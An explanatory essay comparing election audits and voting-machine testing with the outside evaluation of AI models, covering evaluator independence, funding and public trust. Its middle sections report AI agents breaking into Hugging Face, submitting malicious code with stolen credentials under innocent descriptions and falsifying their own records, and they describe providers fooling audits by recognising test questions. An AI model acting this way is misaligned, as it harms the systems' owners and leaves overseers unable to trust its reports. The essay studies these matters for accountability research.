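A dishonest provider can also swap in a different model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The test adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, then counts the answers that would be unlikely to come from the advertised model. But a test may find nothing if the provider recognizes the test questions and sends only those to the advertised model.

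In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use queries that look ordinary, so that a provider is less likely to recognize the audit. The auditor runs an authentic copy of the model and uses it to score and rank the provider's answers together with the copy's answers. If the models are the same, the provider's answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If they keep landing near one end, the models differ. A regulator could run this test if it held a copy of the weights, but an ordinary customer of a closed model could not.

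Providers may learn to imitate a stronger model as well as to recognize test questions. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to copy the traits that identify a stronger one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test questions so that anyone can repeat the check, while keeping others secret and replacing them regularly. If the answers to the secret questions shift while the answers to the public ones stay the same, the provider has probably adapted to the public ones. They recommend outside tests for spotting routine changes and attestation for regulation, which is sensible because a company that could lose its license has a strong reason to fool the tests.

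### Where no independent record exists

How much of the election approach carries over depends on the task:

| Task | Record the model didn't write | Can auditors establish the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A separate program's check of the proof | Yes, once people have read the statement |
| Paying suppliers | Bank records, invoices and delivery notes | Yes, by drawing random payments and invoices |
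| Repairing software | Tests that the agent can't edit | Only for the situations tested |
| Giving medical advice | Patients' health records | Rarely for one patient, perhaps for a large group |
| Keeping someone company | Almost none | No |

Random sampling works for the suppliers because each payment is either right or wrong, and the documents show which. Suppose a companion chatbot makes a million people slightly lonelier. Auditors could read every conversation without finding the harm in any of them. Researchers would have to randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot and compare how they were doing months later. This would be closer to a medical trial than to an election audit. It could estimate an average effect, but researchers could not resolve any remaining doubt with a full count.

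Some harms appear only after the relevant records are gone. A patient who follows bad advice may fall ill years later, when the developer has retired the model and nobody has the conversation. Appel and colleagues mention that American officials must keep federal election materials for 22 months. AI developers could also keep old weights and instructions for a fixed period and publish hashes of them at release. Customers such as hospitals could keep the conversations. Investigators could then put the patient's question to the same model many times and measure how often it gives the bad advice. They would still need medical evidence that the advice caused the illness.

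## Who should choose, pay and supervise the testers?

A record that the developer can't alter is of little use if the developer also decides who may examine it. In the United States, voting-system manufacturers pay federally approved private laboratories to test their products. In Switzerland, the government hires the examiners. In Brazil, the electoral court organizes a test of its own system. These arrangements differ in who sets the scope of the test, who can stop people from using a faulty system, and who can publish a finding that the system's owner would rather keep private.

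### Laboratories that manufacturers pay

A manufacturer that wants a federal certificate for a voting system hires an accredited laboratory to test it. Accreditation means that an official body has checked the laboratory's competence to do the tests. An association of state election directors accredited laboratories until a 2002 law gave the job to the Election Assistance Commission. According to Route Fifty's *Commission taps third lab for vote tests* (2007), the Commission accredited its first two laboratories that February.

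The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) sets out the current procedure for accrediting laboratories. The standards agency NIST assesses a laboratory and recommends it to the Commission, which makes the decision. NIST's assessors return after a year and then every two years.

The conflict-of-interest rules exempt the fee for the certification test itself, which is probably the largest payment involved. The Commission regards this work as the laboratory's duty, not as an outside financial interest. The rules are otherwise strict, even about small things. Employees can't test a system if their spouse owns any stake in the manufacturer, and they may accept coffee and donuts from a manufacturer but not a meal. A laboratory that helped to develop a system can't test it for certification until three years have passed, the hardware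 and software have both changed, and a different laboratory has tested it.

Accredited laboratories have missed serious flaws. The Dominion scanners whose ballot numbers revealed the order in which people voted had passed federal testing. The three systems that California's experts broke into in 2007 had also passed laboratory testing, under an older program run by state election directors. These cases don't prove that the laboratories were lenient, because laboratories check a system against a written standard, while California asked its experts to look for any way to break in.

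The arrangement is defensible. Manufacturers bear the cost of getting their products approved, and they owe the fee whether or not the system passes. The Commission reviews the results and can revoke a laboratory's accreditation. The compulsory penetration tests partly make up for what the written standard leaves out. But the manufacturer picks the laboratory and will need one again for its next version, so a laboratory known for finding problems could lose business even if no one asks it to overlook a flaw. The Commission could remove that pressure by assigning laboratories itself, and manufacturers could still pay.

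The Commission can withdraw a certificate, but the federal program is voluntary, so each state decides whether to bar a system that loses its certificate. The Commission's policy is to publish the documents it receives unless they are protected by law, as a manufacturer's trade secrets can be.

### Examiners that the Swiss government hires

By the end of July 2019, Geneva and Swiss Post had both withdrawn their internet voting systems, which left Switzerland with none. The government asked the Federal Chancellery to redesign the trials, partly to improve supervision and build closer links with researchers. Under the new rules, which took effect in July 2022, the Chancellery commissions the examiners.

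The Swiss Federal Chancellery divides the examination of Swiss Post's e-voting system by subject. Three computer scientists at Bern University of Applied Sciences examine the cryptographic protocol and the software, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense examines Swiss Post's infrastructure and procedures. Other experts examine some of the same areas or try to break into the system. The Chancellery asks whether the system meets the legal requirements, whether the measures against risks are effective, and what could be improved. Examiners can therefore report weaknesses that no written requirement mentions.

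In December 2025, Adamiste reported that Swiss Post met nearly all of 124 criteria for infrastructure and operation. The examiners found the two most serious problems when they visited a data center. The law requires two people to be present during any work on the control components, but the log of the latest work had only one name in it. All six team members also had access to all four components. The system's security depends on at least one of the four being uncompromised, and having four gives little protection if the same person can tamper with all of them.

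Swiss Post responded by giving each component its own lock and keeping the keys in separate safes. Staff who enter the room no longer know the codes to the safes, so they can't work there alone. Adamiste accepted these repairs based on a report from Swiss Post. The whole examination also assumed that Swiss Post's employees told the truth and that the measures described in its documents were in place. Since the only direct inspection exposed both problems, the Chancellery should probably pay for more visits.

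Adamiste also noted three departures from the literal wording of the rules but recommended no action. For example, the rules require all data to stay in Switzerland, but Swiss Post keeps its source code on an American website. Anyone can download that code, so recommending no action was sensible.

In *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System*, the Bern team (Haenni, Koenig and Locher, 2026) lists 27 new issues from the second half of 2025. Swiss Post had fixed three, planned to fix 11 and had replied to the other 13, though not necessarily to the examiners' satisfaction. Another 62 issues from 2024 were still awaiting a planned fix, in most cases a redesigned version due in 2026 or 2027. Some issues are minor, such as a suggestion to simplify a few lines of an algorithm, but the backlog shows that independent examiners can't make the owner act. The federal government can, because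 cantons need its authorization to offer internet voting.

The Chancellery publishes the reports on its website, so Swiss Post can't withhold an unfavorable one. However, the Bern team now discusses its findings with Swiss Post and the Chancellery on an issue tracker, and its published report lists them with less explanation than before. Both teams have examined the system since 2022, so they know it well, but a new team might question things they now take for granted.

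### The Brazilian court tests itself

Brazil's electoral court owns the voting machines, runs the elections, writes the rules for the public test and decides whether to use the machines. Most members of the committee that judges the test come from outside the court, so they can contradict its account of a flaw, but they can't order a test that the court doesn't want. In the latest round, the judging committee asked for a fuller retest of one repair, and the regulating committee refused.

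| | United States | Switzerland | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers? | The manufacturer, from an approved list | The Federal Chancellery | Citizens apply, and a committee approves their plans |
| Who sets the scope? | The Commission, through its guidelines | The Federal Chancellery | The electoral court |
| Who can stop use? | The states | The federal government | The electoral court |
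| Who can publish against the owner's wishes? | The Commission, within legal limits | The Chancellery, and anyone who studies the public code | Participants, after the committee's first report |

Switzerland's arrangement gives the owner the least control. The Chancellery also has an interest in the success of internet voting, but it didn't write the software and doesn't sell it.

### AI evaluators and their access

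AI developers usually choose their own outside evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain that the developer and evaluator almost always negotiate a confidential contract covering scope, access and the right to publish. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. Often they can send prompts to the model but can't look inside it. Some have found that the developer updated the model partway through the evaluation, or substituted a weaker version when its computers were busy.

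The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", to confirm or supplement a company's own. That leaves the company to decide when they are appropriate. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who want to test the next model also have a reason not to upset the developer.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't need the developers' money. They have also had deeper access than most private evaluators, but that access depends largely on the developers' cooperation.

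Developers can give outside evaluators broad access when they choose to. In May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published a report on AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

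### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's next major investigation shows what an evaluator can do without a fee or a legal right of access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to analyze the agents' behavior.

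METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of the investigation's terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for preventing another incident, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

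METR's team interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. It couldn't question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI initially provided only about 285 of the records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much broader set. The additional records made the report considerably better, but METR had no power to require OpenAI to provide them.

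Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 70 records a day, and many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments. So the team relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026). METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the model had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

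An American voting laboratory would have to take an employee off the job for a much weaker connection to the company being tested. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the report asked whether METR could have used other companies' models or models with public weights. Running a model with public weights on OpenAI's premises would have provided a second opinion without sending confidential records to a competitor.

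OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. For example, it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. METR added a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

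One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI controlled the text and METR's future access. Another replied that it was much better than having only the company's account. Both are right about different parts of the work. METR reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had learned to falsify their own records, so OpenAI didn't keep everything embarrassing out of the report. OpenAI had the most influence over what METR could investigate. For the excluded matters, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, though OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

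### What the European Union can demand

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets minimum terms for outside evaluation. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to let qualified independent evaluators test its riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially. They should get enough time, at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The company may not store or analyze their test prompts without permission, which helps prevent it from training its next model to pass the same tests.

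A company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could matter a lot, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on specialized safety evaluation of the most advanced models.

The code still lets the company choose its evaluators, but the European Commission can now appoint its own. The Commission's *Article 92* summarizes its power to evaluate a model, whether to check that the company is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

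Under these rules, the Commission decides what access it needs and sets the deadline. It can ask for the weights, the source code and anything an employee can use, and it can make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. This is sensible because people can become dependent on a regulator too. The company can object to an expert but has no veto.

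| Arrangement | Access | Time | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | Often only the model's answers | Days to a few weeks | Terms rarely public | Depends on the contract |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and staff, but not the main model | Six days on site | No fee, but $400,000 in free model use | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| EU code of practice | May include a version with few safeguards | Usually at least 20 business days | No financial dependence on the company | Evaluators must protect trade secrets |
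| Expert appointed by the Commission | Up to everything an employee can use | The Commission decides | Recent contracts with developers count in judging independence | Experts must keep sensitive information confidential |

The Commission has far more power to gain access to a company than METR had, but its experts have little freedom to speak publicly. If the Commission ignored a serious finding, an expert couldn't publish the confidential evidence for it. A rule requiring the experts' reports to be published with dangerous details and trade secrets removed, as Switzerland does with its examiners' reports, would reduce this problem.

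### Accrediting AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of accredited AI auditors, supervised by a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. They would also rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve on a four-level scale. The best current work reaches only the lowest level. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

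Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could earn money as auditors, so they have a financial interest in the proposal. The proposal is still good, but accredited auditors who only checked a written standard could miss flaws, as the voting laboratories did. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

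### Who should pay?

It seems fair for developers to pay for testing, because they create the risk and profit from the product. Their payments can also grow with the number of models, while a government budget may not. But a tester who wants more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor.

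When evaluations are confidential, a developer can more easily commission several, publish the most favorable report and withhold the others. This gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck, as repeated audits do. A public register that lists each evaluation before it starts would make selective publication much harder.

Public funding removes the tester's need to please a client. Critics doubt that governments have the expertise or speed, and a government can suppress a report for political reasons, as the White House did when it delayed the study of voting machine vulnerabilities. Switzerland partly answers both objections. Its Chancellery hires experts from universities and companies instead of employing them all, and it announces in advance when it will publish their reports, so people would notice if it delayed or withheld one.

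A mixed funding model would collect money from developers without letting each one pay its own tester. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. According to the plan, charitable donations have supported such assessments so far but are too small and unpredictable. With a common fund, an evaluator could criticize one company without losing its only source of income. But the Forum represents the developers, and if they all disliked the evaluators' conclusions, they could stop contributing.

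A compulsory fee would prevent that, especially if a public body chose the evaluators and set the minimum scope. American voting machine manufacturers already pay for tests against a standard they don't control, which is a precedent if developers object to paying for tests they didn't ask for. The EU rules address another possible concern, the protection of developers' secrets, by requiring experts to have security procedures and keep sensitive information confidential. Evaluators would also need a legal right of access, since METR needed an invitation for each visit even though it took no payment from OpenAI.

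## Do public tests and audits persuade the public?

An independent tester can produce strong evidence that most people never hear about or don't believe. An audit's risk limit describes how well the procedure catches wrong results. It doesn't depend on whether voters trust the auditors, so researchers have to ask voters what they believe.

Many Trump voters distrusted the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, despite audit evidence that the count was accurate. Voters cast almost 95% of ballots on paper that officials could audit, up from less than 80% in 2016, and states held more audits than ever before, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Nov 2021 election integrity survey* (2021). Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) studied the results of those audits and concluded that the count was accurate. Stewart (2022) points out that, by the most common measures,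 Americans were on average more confident in the election machinery after 2020 than after 2016, but they were also more polarized about it.

### Does hearing about an audit help?

Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence*, ran experiments on 2,000 Americans. In one, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some read nothing more. The rest also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, and some of them were told how much the audited count differed from the original, either 0.02% or 1%.

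People who read only that an audit had confirmed the outcome were no more confident than people who read nothing about an audit. Adding a figure slightly raised confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won. The version people read explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers. It made no significant difference to how secure and accurate they thought the election was, or to whether they believed the count reflected what voters wanted. Only two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, so chance may have played a part in those two.

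A discrepancy of 1% reassured people about as much as one of 0.02%, although 1% is more than three times Joe Biden's winning margin in Georgia. Jaffe and colleagues consider this rational, since the audit confirmed the winner either way. Any precise figure may also make an audit sound thorough.

In the other main experiment, participants compared pairs of imaginary counties and chose the one whose election results they thought were more reliable. They were most likely to choose a county that posted its audit results publicly and least likely to choose one that kept them from the public. They preferred audits of 10% of the ballots to audits of 1%, and audits by outside contractors to audits by election officials. The number of discrepancies the auditors found (0, 10 or 100) made no consistent difference.

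Republicans were also much more likely to trust an election that a Republican had won, and Democrats were much less likely to. Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors, whom Democrats trusted less. Jaffe and colleagues trace this difference to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders to review the 2020 vote. In most other respects, audits affected supporters of the two parties similarly.

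### The trouble with small samples

A risk-limiting audit can confirm a clear win by checking a few hundred ballots, which statisticians count as an advantage. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) suspected that voters would disagree. In March 2021 they described an election with about three million voters to 105 US residents and asked whether a risk-limiting audit would strengthen their confidence in the result. They then revealed how many ballots the auditors had checked, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 depending on the margin, and asked again.

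| Group | Said yes before learning the number | Said yes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 participants | 70% | 44% |
| 50 Democrats | 66% | 50% |
| 23 Republicans | 87% | 39% |
| 21 independents | 67% | 38% |

The groups are too small to say much about party differences, and the design probably exaggerated the drop. Just before telling participants that the number was 500, the researchers asked them how many ballots the auditors should check. The median answer was 6.9%, or about 200,000 ballots, so 500 was likely to disappoint them. The researchers also told participants that the auditors were "99% certain" the outcome was correct. A 1% risk limit doesn't mean that, so the participants who didn't believe the figure had reason to doubt it.

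Dalela and colleagues suggest auditing more ballots than the statistics require. That might help if officials checked 10% of the ballots, but a modest increase probably wouldn't. Participants who saw a sample of 2,000 ballots did not lose significantly less confidence than those who saw one of 50. A cheaper option is to explain how officials chose the sample size. Most participants said they would be more confident if it came from an openly available scientific paper or from independent experts, or if all the parties had agreed on it.

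### Showing people the process

Explaining an audit seems to persuade people more than just announcing it. In the weeks before the 2024 election, researchers showed more than 6,000 Americans either a graphic about one jurisdiction's audit or a graphic about recycling. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports that the audit graphics raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections, and that explaining the process step by step worked better than presenting the results. Independents responded most. The graphics did not raise viewers' trust in their own local elections or in national ones. The Elections Group offers the graphics as templates to election officials, so it has an interest in their success, and its summary gives no effect sizes.

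For *Election Transparency* (2026), Case, Atkeson and colleagues surveyed 2,439 Florida voters, including a control group. They showed some voters their own county's audit report and others an interactive website with audit results and ballot images from Leon County. They concluded that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the format matters. Ballot images let people check the count for themselves, but careless publication can expose how someone voted, as the Georgia ballot records did. Case and colleagues processed the images to protect privacy before posting them.

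Some of the clearest figures come from an experiment on counting safeguards in general, reported in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026). Some of the 4,538 participants watched a video in which Stephen Richer, then a senior election official in Maricopa County, Arizona, explained how the county protects its count. Others watched a car advertisement. The video raised trust in Maricopa's count by about 0.27 on a four-point scale, equivalent to 27 in every 100 people moving up one point. The effect was similar across parties, but the video barely raised trust in counts outside Maricopa.

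The effect of a single video may not last. In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues report that a federal video on election security raised trust even when people then watched Donald Trump alleging fraud, but a week later they found no effect from either video. Longer contact might have a greater effect. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections* describes two-hour tours of Maricopa's election facilities that raised trust, particularly among people who arrived skeptical, though a county can't give every voter a tour.

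Reading about audits sometimes has no measurable effect on voters' confidence. Sosland describes a survey in *Three Years After the Insurrection, Voters Are Not Confident About Election Security* in which voters read about post-election audits and two other safeguards. Afterwards, 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans were confident about the security of future elections, and neither figure had changed by more than the margin of error.

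None of these experiments involved a hacking test, so they don't show how people react when testers fail to break in or when they find a real flaw. News of a failed attempt might reassure people, or it might remind them that voting machines are computers. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* describes an experiment after the 2018 midterms in which unsupported fraud claims lowered confidence, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. People could react differently to a tester's report, which contains evidence and may come with a repair.

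### How Georgia's hand count became evidence against it

Georgia's hand count of all five million ballots in 2020 did not settle the matter, which suggests that a bigger sample was not mainly what people wanted. The count also gave critics new material. The state had posted the auditors' tally sheets online, and an activist named Joe Rossi found inconsistencies in the data. In 2021 Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, wrote to the State Election Board about Rossi's work and called the audit report "sloppy, inconsistent".

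State investigators answered in 2022 that people who count five million ballots by hand will always make some mistakes, and that the audit was meant to confirm the winner. Fulton County later promised to improve its audits. The county and the board agreed that there was no intentional misconduct and that the errors did not affect the result, according to NPR's *The FBI seizure of Georgia 2020 election ballots relies on debunked claims* (2026).

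That didn't end the dispute. In January 2026 the FBI seized more than 650 boxes of ballots and records from the county. The FBI agent's affidavit listed five alleged defects in the 2020 election, and Fulton County Board of Elections' *Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) quotes the one about inconsistent batch tallies in the hand count. NPR found that the affidavit left out key conclusions from the state's investigations, including that the errors did not affect the accuracy of the county's results.

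Seven months after the raid, the Justice Department had released no evidence of wrongdoing, but the raid's supporters still had questions, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What the Fulton County election warehouse raid did and did not accomplish* (2026). Hand counts need election workers, and the department had also demanded the names of thousands of people who worked on the 2020 election. A federal judge blocked the demand, warning that it could discourage people from taking part in future elections.

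Opinion about the raid split along party lines. In polls reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians, even many Republicans, oppose a federal election takeover* (2026), about three in four likely Republican primary voters supported it, while 89% of likely Democratic primary voters disapproved. PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026) reported that the fight over the records continued into late November, when a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board a digital copy. A judge intervened hours before the handover, according to Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026).

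Georgia's officials had also used the audit politically. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said it proved that "no votes were flipped" and cited it in court when voters sued for the right to mark ballots by hand. But no audit can detect votes that ballot-marking devices misprinted.

Stark claims that officials ran the election badly and have little evidence that the outcome was right. He does not claim that there is strong evidence the outcome was wrong, and he complains that Raffensperger blurred the two claims. People who believe the election was stolen blur them too when they treat every mistake in the audit as proof.

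### Flaws as political material

Reports of flaws get similar treatment. According to the Reuters story in the Miami Herald, some White House officials feared that the withheld report on voting machines would hurt voters' confidence, and some Democrats worried that the administration would use the investigation to push states toward paper ballots. Lower confidence might not keep people from voting, since research has found only a weak causal link between confidence and turnout (MIT Election Lab's *Voter confidence*).

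Holding back the report did not keep the subject out of politics. In July 2026, Trump spoke publicly about "shocking vulnerabilities" in the election system. ABC News reported in *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) that the declassified documents he promoted cast doubt on some of his claims.

Officials may stop sharing their security information if they expect others to use it against them. Parks (2026), in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*, reports that many local officials from across the political spectrum were avoiding sharing such information with the federal government for this reason. That protects them from political attacks but makes it harder for counties to learn about one another's problems.

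### When is a test just theater?

Participants in the experiments often cared more about how officials ran and announced an audit than about what the auditors found. An audit that is well presented but checks little might therefore persuade people as well as a thorough one, so a rise in public confidence doesn't show that a test was sound.

Stark calls recounts and audits "security theater" when nobody has kept proper track of the ballots. Majumdar and colleagues similarly call AI red-teaming "performative" if nobody acts on the findings. An audit can also be staged to alarm people. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) distinguishes good audits from "sham reviews", whose harms include disinformation and lost trust in results.

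Georgia's investigators reasonably answered people who saw fraud in every mismatch by pointing out that the hand count changed the statewide margin by only 0.0099%. But this doesn't address Stark's objection that nobody could show the ballots were complete or the printouts correct. The Swiss Federal Chancellery replied to its critics that its 2019 hacking test was one security measure among many, which is fair as long as the organizers don't claim more than the test showed.

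A public test or audit is more likely to be theater if a bad result couldn't have delayed or stopped the system's use. In Washington, the election board responded to a bad result by dropping electronic ballot return a few weeks before the vote. Georgia has been slower to act on known weaknesses. Its lawmakers had banned the use of QR codes to count votes, but they postponed the ban and decided to keep the machines until 2028, according to WABE's *Fight over Georgia voting system escalates ahead of November elections*. If an AI company brings in a red team two days before a launch it has already advertised, it probably doesn't intend to act on a serious finding.

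Organizers should also limit their announcement to problems the test could have detected. Raffensperger's claim about flipped votes went beyond that, and so would an AI company's claim that a model is safe because testers spent a weekend looking for offensive jokes. It helps if organizers say beforehand what would count as failure, because a company that sets its threshold after seeing the scores can always choose one its model passes. Risk-limiting audits set their risk limit and stopping rule in advance.

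Majumdar and colleagues want organizations to track their findings, fix the most serious ones and check that the fixes don't cause new problems. Brazil's retests come fairly close to this.

### Trust in AI evaluations

We can't tell from the election experiments whether outside evaluation makes people trust AI more. Voters' reactions to an audit depend partly on whether their candidate won, and AI evaluations don't have candidates who win or lose. People also use AI models themselves, often every day, and may trust their own experience over any report. The criticism from Majumdar and colleagues shows that some experts doubt current red-teaming, but not whether a better evaluation would change their minds.

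Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a favorable report on a model, an unfavorable one or none, and varying who paid the evaluator. They should then track what people do over several weeks, such as whether they check the model's medical advice with a doctor. More trust isn't always the right outcome, because if an unfavorable report didn't lower people's trust, the evaluation would have failed to warn them. Researchers could also ask experts to forecast the model's failure rate before and after reading the evaluation, and later compare both forecasts with the failures that customers reported.
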